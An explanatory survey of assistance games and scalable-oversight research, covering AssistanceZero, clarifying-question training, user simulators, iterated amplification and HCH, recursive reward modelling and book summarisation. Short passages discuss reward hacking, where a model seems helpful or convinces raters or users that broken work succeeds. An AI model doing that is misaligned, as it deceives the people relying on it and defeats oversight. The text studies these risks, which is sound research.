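For instance, if the network gives an 80% probability that a cell should contain wood, the search assigns a value of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 to placing wood there. If the probability is 40%, the value is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence or work elsewhere.

After a batch of play, training adjusts all four outputs. The action probabilities move towards the choices the search made, and the reward estimate moves towards the reward that followed. The other two outputs move towards the true blueprint and the actions the human took. The improved network then guides the next round of search. This is the same cycle of search and distillation that Christiano compared to iterated amplification.

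The house predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18%. An assistant whose network had no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing, which is expected because the game's clues arrive over time.

The new assistant built 27% of the house when paired with the same simulated human that PPO had failed to help. The human's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house, while the human alone completed 71%. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly.

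### Choosing a human model

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may still fail with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version approximates the noisily rational person described in earlier sections. Three learned by imitation from 18 games played by five people, who built alone in half the games and with an experienced player's help in the rest. The last three combined imitation with planning through a method called piKL, in which a tree search looks for actions that earn reward but favors those to which the imitation model assigns high probability.

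This table compares the best imitation and piKL models with the two reward-maximising ones. The prediction error is the cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
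| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build far faster than people but predict their actions badly. The imitation model predicts individual actions best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors add up. One odd move leads to a situation unlike those in its data, where its next move is more likely to be wrong. Planning corrects most of this with little loss of accuracy. The match with people's speed partly reflects tuning, because the researchers could set how closely the search followed the imitation model. With a looser setting, the model built 60% of the house in five minutes, compared with 36% with a tighter one.

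They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the other seven. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst, so the researchers chose the piKL model based on all 18 games for the main experiments. Assuming that people are close to rational produced the least helpful assistants, which supports the previous section's concern about misspecified human models.

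### Results in simulation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others that resemble common AI products. The first imitates people building houses, without seeing the blueprint, and acts only when it is confident about what the human will do next. This is similar to the way a coding tool such as GitHub Copilot completes a programmer's line. The second starts from the first and learns to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games, much as chat models learn from example answers before RLHF. With the piKL human, the results were:

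| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human 66 actions, or about 27%, while the others saved four or five. The comparison is not quite even, because the imitator had only nine games of expert help to learn from, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The comparison also leaves out full RLHF. The researchers explain that people would have had to judge single actions in isolation, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

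Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody knew which assistant they had. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the averages were 1.7 for the imitator, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

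Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. The literal robot in the block game could not be corrected this way. The study had only 16 participants, all building small houses, so it is stronger evidence that the method works with real people than of how much it helps them.

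### What a blueprint leaves out

CIRL is motivated by the fact that people can't write down exactly what they want, but in this game the goal is written down in full, block by block. Although the assistant doesn't see the goal while helping a new person, its training used the true blueprint of every practice house to calculate rewards and correct the network's predictions. To train an assistant for someone's career or health in the same way, designers would need a large collection of practice goals and a reliable way to score progress towards each one.

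The blueprint also avoids several problems from earlier sections. The human can look at it at any time, never changes their mind about it and can't be wrong about what it contains. The network can always represent the true goal, so the assistant can't become certain of a false one because the true one is missing. There is also no off switch, so the experiment doesn't test whether the assistant would defer to a human who wanted to stop it. The experiment does show, for the first time, that an assistant can learn a detailed goal from behaviour when there are far too many possible goals to list.

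### How much fast learning can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. It also avoids part of the problem by looking for the best response to one fixed human model, whereas the full game requires finding the best pair of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this harder problem in games where each player moves once per round. Over many rounds, their algorithms reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint reward, which is the limit for efficient methods described earlier.

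The method treats the assistant's policy as a menu that pairs each action the human might take with the assistant's response. The human, who knows θ, picks the best pair. Adding an option never makes the menu worse, but it helps less when the menu already has many good options. This property of diminishing returns is called *submodularity*.

A standard argument shows where the 63% comes from in the simplest case, when the human's actions are only signals. With ten signals, the menu has room for ten responses. The method builds the menu one response at a time, always adding the one that raises the expected reward most. Adding all ten responses from the best possible menu would close the whole gap between the current menu and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those ten must close at least a tenth of the gap by itself. Each step therefore leaves at most 90% of the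 gap, and ten steps leave at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the finished menu earns at least 65% of the best reward. With more signals, this guarantee falls towards 63%. When the human's actions also have effects of their own, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need a more elaborate method, which plans with mixtures of menus and then converts the result into a single menu.

The human and assistant also have to learn at the same time, so each must adapt to a partner who keeps changing. In the proposed solution, the human calculates a plan for both players and rarely revises it. The assistant learns which response works best for each human action, and adjusts quickly when the plan changes. The average shortfall from the 63% share then shrinks roughly as one over the fourth root of the number of rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing new plans, it shrinks roughly as one over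 the square root. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

These results hold even if the human's preferences change from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on what happened earlier in the game. But they assume that the assistant sees the reward after each round, which the robot in CIRL can't use, and that the human follows the prescribed algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens in long games with a single goal, such as building a house.

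### From blocks to messages

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language models with an assistance game instead of RLHF. The players' actions would be chat messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. Each θ would be a task description from a large collection. One language model would simulate the human, perhaps after further training on real chats, and another would use the task description to judge whether the conversation had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

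An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because it wouldn't know the task at the start and its reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would also have less reason to deceive, because the judge would still give it a low score if it convinced the simulated human that a broken program worked. Hidden tests would reward it for finding bugs the human hadn't noticed. All of this depends on a judge that can tell whether the task is done, so the plan doesn't help with tasks too large for anyone to judge.

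Several groups have built systems with much of this structure, though most don't call them assistance games. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small chat model with a simulated user who had a hidden goal, such as a particular article to write. They scored each reply by simulating the next few turns and measuring task success, length and how engaging the conversation was. When the simulated user asked for code to split a text into words, the model without this training assumed that it should also convert everything to lower case and delete common words, while the trained model asked first.

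The gains on difficult tasks were modest. The share of coding tests passed rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%, compared with the untrained one. Some participants said it made them think of things they hadn't considered, but one complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate question-answering test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

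*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding assistant that could question a simulated user for up to ten rounds before writing a short program. The user could see a reference solution, and the program had to pass ten hidden tests. The untrained assistant succeeded 6.9% of the time without asking anything and 22.4% of the time when it could ask. After training, it succeeded 40.4% of the time, the same as the much larger GPT-4o. During training, a second model saw the reference solution and scored each of the assistant's messages. When this model couldn't see the solution, the trained assistant succeeded only 31.2% of the time. Here too, training relied on a goal hidden from the assistant but available to the designers. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses a similar method for chat. A teacher model sees the simulated user's beliefs and goals and writes example replies, and a student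 model learns to produce them without that information.

### Asking or waiting to be corrected

A question is useful only if its answer matters and the user can provide it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that removing details from descriptions of software problems cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model to ask about the missing details before the agent started work. With a simulated user answering, the agent solved as many problems when the small model asked the questions as when GPT-5 did. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

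*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" in which θ is a description in ordinary language. According to the paper, existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. Its assistant therefore looks only a step or two ahead. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble of answering.

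Suppose a user asks for a summary, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they want a short one and a 30% chance that they want a detailed one. The right version is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant gets only one attempt, writing the short version is worth 7. Asking first is worth 10 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the question to the user, so it should ask if *c* is below 3. If the user can correct a wrong version at a cost of *k*, acting at once is worth

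0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − k) = 10 − 0.3k

Asking is now better only if *c* is less than 0.3*k*. When a correction is no more trouble than a question, the assistant should write the short version, since the user will have to correct it only 30% of the time. This doesn't apply to actions that nobody can undo, such as throwing out the box of old papers.

On a set of household planning tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences without any training. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. General reasoning models were worse than the assistant at deciding when to ask, and they asked less often when set to reason for longer. The users in these tests were simulated, though the researchers made sure the assistant's model of the user differed from the simulator.

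The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) writes only highly predictable text, such as routine code, and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. It doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal. The Minecraft assistant that similarly acted only when it could predict the human's next move built just 2.3% of the house, but programs may contain much more routine work.

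### Simulated users and real ones

All the training methods that use simulated users need a model of the human, and a language model told to act like a user may be a poor one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else constant. One simulator was a language model role-playing a user. Another had learned from the user's side of real conversations, an approach from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025).

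Training raised the first assistant's average score from AI judges from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with the same role-playing user it had trained with. But in a study of 283 real people, participants preferred it to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the first assistant 57% of the time. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write clear, well-organised messages, whereas real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger model trained on real conversations did. As in Minecraft, the human models that learned from people's behaviour produced the better assistants.

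Wu and colleagues also trained with a role-playing user, and their participants did notice an improvement on the same kinds of writing tasks. It isn't clear why the two studies' results differ, because they used different starting models, rewards and ways of measuring preference.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by having them produce private thoughts and a rating after each of the assistant's replies. The assistant doesn't see these, but the ratings can serve as a reward for training it. An assistant rewarded for the simulated user's opinion of each reply can increase its reward by seeming helpful, which is the weakness of RLHF that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to avoid by scoring the conversation against the hidden goal.

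## A model learns to apply a permutation many times

The assistants in the previous section trained on goals their designers could check, such as a blueprint or a set of hidden tests. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that nobody can check this way. To see whether its training loop works, Christiano and colleagues tried it on five puzzles whose answers a computer can easily work out, but did not use those answers in training. A short program played the part of the human.

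### Thirteen applications, split in half

The first puzzle uses a *permutation*, a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set and never sends two items to the same place. Here is one for the numbers 1 to 8:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Applying the rule once takes 1 to 5, and applying it again takes 5 to 2. The model, X, has to answer questions such as "where does 1 land after 13 applications?" Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, the human splits this question into three:

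1. Where does 1 land after 6 applications? (On 4.)
2. Where does 4 land after 6 applications? (On 3.)
3. Where does 3 go in one application? (To 7.)

The answer is 7. The third subquestion is a *primitive question*, which the human can look up in the table and which always gets a correct answer. The other two go to copies of X. If X can't answer them yet, it can learn to in the same way. To answer a question about 6 applications, the human asks X two questions about 3 applications. Since 3 is twice 1 plus 1, a question about 3 applications needs three lookups.

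Halving the question saves work only because of distillation. Once X can answer questions about 6 applications in one pass, the human can answer a question about 13 with two answers from X and one lookup. Someone who carried out every split would go from the question about 13 applications to two about 6, four about 3 and finally 13 lookups, as many as following the rule one step at a time.

The real puzzles had up to 64 items and asked about 2 to 63 applications. They fall into five levels:

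| Number of applications | What the human needs |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Lookups only |
| 4–7 | X's answers for 2–3 applications |
| 8–15 | X's answers for 4–7 |
| 16–31 | X's answers for 8–15 |
| 32–63 | X's answers for 16–31 |

At the start, X answers at random, so its help is useless to the human for questions below the first row. The human can answer first-row questions without help, and X soon learns to copy those answers. The human can then use X's help to answer second-row questions correctly, X learns those answers too, and so on down the table.

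Christiano and colleagues found that, at every level, X was slightly less accurate than the amplified human it was copying. The amplified human was slightly less accurate than X was on the simpler questions it asked X, because each of its answers depends on several of X's. If X is right about 6 applications 99% of the time, the two answers needed for 13 applications will both be right only about 98% of the time.

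### Four processes at once

X needs a very large number of training examples, far more than a person could produce by working through each question. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H′, to predict what the human would do. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The human answers some questions with help from copies of X, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
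2. H′ trains on these records and learns to predict the human's next subquestion or final answer.
3. H′ takes the human's place and answers many more questions with help from copies of X.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers by ordinary supervised learning.

In the example, the record from the first process includes both questions about 6 applications. By the fourth process, only "1 after 13 applications" and "7" remain.

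H′ has a much easier task than X. It has to learn the halving rule and how to use the subanswers, but it doesn't have to work out where any number ends up. However, the subanswers change as X improves, so H′ keeps facing new situations and the human has to keep supplying records throughout training. X's training answers also change, because they come from a system that contains X. To keep training stable, Christiano and colleagues took the subanswers from an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

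The human and H′ never see the whole permutation, only the entries they look up. This matters for questions about material too long for one person to read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking for the largest risks in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. A person might be able to split this question without reading the whole document, and the subquestions could concern smaller and smaller parts of it. X does take in all the material. In the experiments, it processed each permutation once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

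### Why the finished model keeps no tree

The finished model needs no subquestions because the tree of questions was used only to produce training examples, and each example used one level of the tree. Training does not require X to halve numbers internally.

X may therefore find its own method. The permutation above happens to be a single loop through all eight numbers, so applying it 8 times returns every number to where it started, and applying it 13 times has the same effect as applying it 5 times. A model that learned this could use a shortcut that isn't in the human's rule. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. The drawback is that nobody can check the finished model's answer by reading through its subquestions.

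### Results on five tasks

The other four puzzles work in a similar way. In two of them, the model sees a network of points joined by lines:

| Task | Question | How the human splits it | Calls to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after 13 applications? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is x, if x is defined as f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
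| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first star, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

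The shortest-path task is unusual because the human answers one of its questions by asking X the same question. To find the first step from x to y, the human asks X for that step, then gets a second suggestion, which is either another answer from X or a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are neighbours of x, the human asks X how far each one is from y and picks the closer one. Early in training, most of the usable suggestions are random neighbours. As X gets better at judging distances, the human picks better first steps, and X learns from those.

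Christiano and colleagues compared X with a model trained directly on the correct answers. Both methods trained on puzzles that grew gradually from size 8 to size 64. Amplification solved all five tasks, at worst with a modest slowdown. OpenAI explained that the goal was to match ordinary training with less information, not to beat it.

Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the human, roughly a thousand times fewer than the tens of millions of correct answers needed for ordinary training. X still trained on a huge number of examples, but H′ and the copies of X produced them.

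This took about twice as much computation per question, because producing the examples took about as much computation as learning from them. Producing one example meant running X and H′ 3 to 10 times each, and X then trained on that example about 10 times. The researchers produced the examples on a separate machine while X was training, so the whole process took no longer.

### What made the puzzles easy

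The program that played the human never gets tired or confused, and its rules are simple enough for H′ to learn from a few thousand records. The experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up real questions, or whether a model could learn how they do it. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model as H′. They could also measure X's accuracy against correct answers, which aren't available for the tasks amplification is meant for.

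The researchers also had to choose the training questions carefully, because X can help only with kinds of questions it has practised. For the permutations, they first picked one of the five levels at random and then a number within it, so a fifth of the questions were about 2 or 3 applications. If they had picked evenly from 2 to 63, 3% of the questions would have been that easy. More than half would have been about 32 or more applications, and X can learn nothing useful from those until it has mastered the other four levels. For a real task, designers would start with the questions they care about and then have to work out which subquestions will come up.

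### The same loop with a score from outside

Board-game programs already used a similar loop, with a tree search in place of the human. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it *Expert Iteration* and tested it on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

Their results show that a network distilled from a search can make that search much stronger. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulated games in the original search, which takes about as much extra time as consulting the network, raised its win rate only to 56%.

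AlphaZero, whose search method the Minecraft assistant borrowed, uses the same loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a network with two outputs: a probability *p* for each move and a prediction *v* of the final result. Leaving out a small term that discourages large weights, training minimises

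(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

Here *z* is the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), π(a) is how strongly the search favoured move *a*, and the sum is over all moves. The first term trains the network to predict the result, which the rules of the game determine. The second term is the distillation step, which trains the network to copy the search. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero lost no games.

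Iterated amplification has the distillation step but no *z*. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect. Every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, and this gives the program a signal that amplification lacks. He said this difference was part of the reason for running the experiments, which suggest that training can stay stable without an outside score, at least when the human's rules are correct.

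If the human forgets the extra application for odd numbers, they treat 3 applications as 2, and therefore 6 as 4 and 13 as 8. Eight applications of the permutation above bring 1 back to 1, so the human answers 1 instead of 7. X would learn this mistaken rule as readily as the correct one and would match its training answers just as well. By contrast, a chess program with a similar mistake in its search would start to lose games.

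For the permutation, a programmer could find the mistake by applying the rule 13 times. Many of the questions that Christiano and colleagues have in mind cannot be checked this way, because the answers depend partly on values. Someone comparing two transit systems, for instance, has to decide how much money convenience is worth. That judgement enters the training only through how the human combines the subanswers, and the researchers hope that X will learn it along with the skills it needs for the task.

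They see this as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning. To learn what people want from a task beyond human scale, an IRL system would have to predict what they would prefer if they could think for much longer. That requires an extremely detailed model of human thought, and nobody can observe people's true preferences to check it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a similar point about the preferences behind everyday behaviour.

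### Millions of copies of one person

If distillation were perfect, each new version of X would answer exactly as the previous amplified human did. The first version would answer like a person working alone, and the second like a person assisted by several copies of the first. Christiano calls the ideal limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each subquestion exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. HCH is in effect an enormous tree of copies of one person.

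If everyone in the tree asks five subquestions and the splitting continues for ten levels, the bottom level contains 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, consultations, and the whole tree contains about 12.2 million. At an hour each, they would take one person almost 1,400 years without a break. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that X would match HCH perfectly only with unlimited data, training time and model size.

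The definition of HCH determines a single answer only if the questions eventually become easy enough for someone to answer alone. Suppose everyone passes the question about 13 applications to the machine and repeats its answer. An answer of 7 would satisfy the definition, because the person's answer would match the machine's, but so would any other number. The halving rule avoids this because the number of applications shrinks each time. The shortest-path rule doesn't always lead to a smaller question, so it relies on lookups and random neighbours to rule out wrong answers.

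Hubinger thinks a tree made only of people has a reasonable chance of being safe because designers can choose and instruct the people, although the people could still follow a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. The tree's capability is a separate question. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce by splitting up the work, HCH won't solve them.

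### Copying an answer or earning approval

In the 2018 experiments, X learned by imitating the amplified human's answers. In another version, which Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, X proposes an answer, the amplified human rates it, and reinforcement learning trains X to get high ratings. In the permutation task, X might propose 7 as the answer, and the human would use copies of X to check it. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need such rewards.

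Ratings can help when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. The amplified human may be able to check a proof that it couldn't write, so X could find proofs that no amplified human would have written. But X would also get high ratings for answers that look better than they are. Hubinger points out that an idea can seem compelling, earn a high rating and turn out to be useless when somebody tries it. If it takes years to discover this, a system trained on ratings might look better than one trained by imitation when it is worse.

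The limit of the imitation version is HCH, which contains only people, while the limit of the ratings version is a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained to win the approval of the person below it, who in turn relies on other models trained for approval. Hubinger considers it much harder to guarantee that this tree is safe. A possible fix is for people to write down their own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it, which in principle leads back to HCH. Imitation can have the same problem, though. If the human searches through a huge number of possible answers for the one that copies of X rate most highly, X will learn to imitate the result, even when that answer fooled the raters.

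In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which they describe as an instance of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward instead of imitation. People first train simple assistants with human feedback, much as in RLHF, and then use them to help judge the work of a more capable system. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading the whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another follows how the characters develop, and others check the grammar and the flow of the prose. A person uses their reports to rate the novel, and those ratings train the system that writes it. The method works only if judging a novel is easier than writing one and the assistants cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense,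 training won't reward a sensible one. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the systems it helps to train.

### Whether several copies are better than one

All these versions depend on the assumption that a human working with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Otherwise, X can't learn anything from the amplified human's answers. The permutation task meets the assumption by design, since anyone who knows where numbers land after 6 applications can work out where they land after 13.

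Christiano and colleagues argue that the assumption is also realistic for other tasks, because organisations often achieve much more than their members could alone, and coordinating copies of a model should be easier than managing people. The copies have no careers to protect and no conflicting interests, as long as each is trained only to answer the question it receives. They can also work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to divide among people working at the same time.

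The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient either. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. If distillation preserved the whole gain and every round added another 10%, X would be about 2.6 times as good on the same measure after ten rounds. Because X learns from this gain, progress stops at the first level where splitting a question no longer helps.

The next experiments needed questions that are harder to decompose than a permutation. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed three projects, including one on high-school mathematics that would test whether a model that learns to decompose problems can do better than one trained directly on the answers.

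## Summarising a book by summarising its parts

The permutation task splits into parts that make sense by themselves, but a scene in a novel may make sense only to someone who has read the earlier chapters. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, trained a model to summarise whole novels by splitting them up.

The study used GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. Many current models can take in a whole novel at once, so they don't need it split up to fit. The study still matters as an early large-scale test of whether people can train a model on a real task that they see only in pieces.

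### From 200 passages to one summary

A simple program decided where to cut each book. It divided the text into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined neighbouring summaries together, the model summarised the result, and this continued until there was one summary of the whole book. For a typical book, the levels looked roughly like this:

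| Level | What the model summarises | Number of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of the book | 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 |

Each step usually made the text five to ten times shorter. The model's input also included its summaries of earlier parts of the book at the same level, as far as they would fit. When it summarised pages 5 and 6, for instance, its input could include its summaries of pages 1 to 4.

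Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of iterated amplification, but it leaves out two parts of the original scheme. A program always split the task in the same way, so no person or model had to choose the subquestions. They also omitted the final distillation step of training a model to go straight from book to summary, which would have required a model that could read far more text. The finished system therefore had to work through the whole tree for every book. One advantage is that a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it down through the levels to the passage it came from.

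### Judging a summary without reading the book

People first wrote example summaries, which the model learned to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons for RLHF. A single model learned to write summaries at every level. For the higher levels, people worked from summaries written by an existing version of the model.

Splitting books into passages saved a great deal of time. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and another hour to write a summary. They took about two and a half minutes to read a single passage, then four minutes to write a summary or one and a half to compare two. Wu and colleagues estimate that people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 of these small tasks.

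The drawback of this saving was that people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above level 0 was itself a series of summaries. Suppose a passage says that a character fainted and the model's summary says that she died. At level 1, a summary that repeats the death matches its input and gets a good rating, while one that corrected the mistake would look inaccurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked people and the model to be able to look up the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They chose the simpler version because the model could read little at once and because checking the book would have made the work harder for people.

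Training started at the bottom of the tree, for the same reason that the permutation model had to master 2 or 3 applications before it could help with 13. People can't say much about a summary of passage summaries until the passage summaries are reasonable. The model first practised on the opening passages of books, then on the first level-1 summary as well, and finally on the whole tree. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. This is encouraging for amplification because it means skills learned on small parts can carry over to larger ones. But further training on the whole tree made the largest model worse, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why or rule out a bug.

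### Ratings against human summaries

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, according to Goodreads. The model had not seen any of them in training. Two people read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average were much better than the model's. The largest model did significantly better after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone.

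Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level did when people judged each one against the text it summarised. This is what one would expect if errors accumulate from level to level. For example, if each level keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail survives all four levels only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Each summary might look fairly good even though most of the important details were lost along the way.

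### What disappeared between the levels

Some errors arose in the summaries of individual passages because a passage did not contain enough information. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised the scene as a marriage proposal. In a mystery, the summary of an early passage can also leave out a detail that becomes important only when the murderer is revealed 200 pages later.

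Even good summaries of each passage can miss a theme that develops across the book. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds up through many small gestures. Each gesture is too minor to include in a summary of its chapter, so the final summary leaves out the theme. Readers complained that the model's summaries listed events without explaining what the story was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The model also confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong people.

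Non-fiction seemed easier to summarise. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and all six were among the 11 with the highest-rated summaries. Wu and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that stories are especially hard.

In a smaller test, the researchers tried to answer 100 questions about books and film scripts from the summaries. Ordinary summaries clearly answered only 10. The researchers then repeated the question at every level of the tree and asked the model either to answer it or to summarise whatever was relevant, which answered 29. Both methods divided the text in the same places, so much of the information missing from the ordinary summaries was lost because the model wrote them without seeing the question. However, the second method had to go through the whole book again for each question.

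### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research non-profit Ought studied the same problem without machine learning. It used the term *factored cognition* for dividing a complex piece of thinking among people who each see only a small part of it. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment that tested whether such a group could tell true claims about a film review from false ones.

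An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built the best case for the claim, true or not, from smaller claims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined each step. The judges never saw the review. One judge might see only a smaller claim and its quotes and estimate how likely the claim was to be true. Another might see only the main claim and the smaller ones, and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller ones were.

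At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Ought compared these full arguments, which it called depth 2, with two simpler versions:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
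| One step of a longer argument (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

When the judges saw the claim alone and had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims, so they could not have done well by guessing. At depth 2, the group caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

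Even these figures are on the high side, because Ought chose the rule for accepting a step after seeing the results, and picked a different rule for each depth so that few false claims would be accepted. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that the choice of rule made a large difference. With three other rules, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The results also don't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

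Some true claims were rejected because every step had to pass. An average depth-2 argument had about four steps. If judges approve a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The rule helps catch false claims, because one bad step is enough to expose them, but it also makes longer arguments more likely to fail even when every step is sound.

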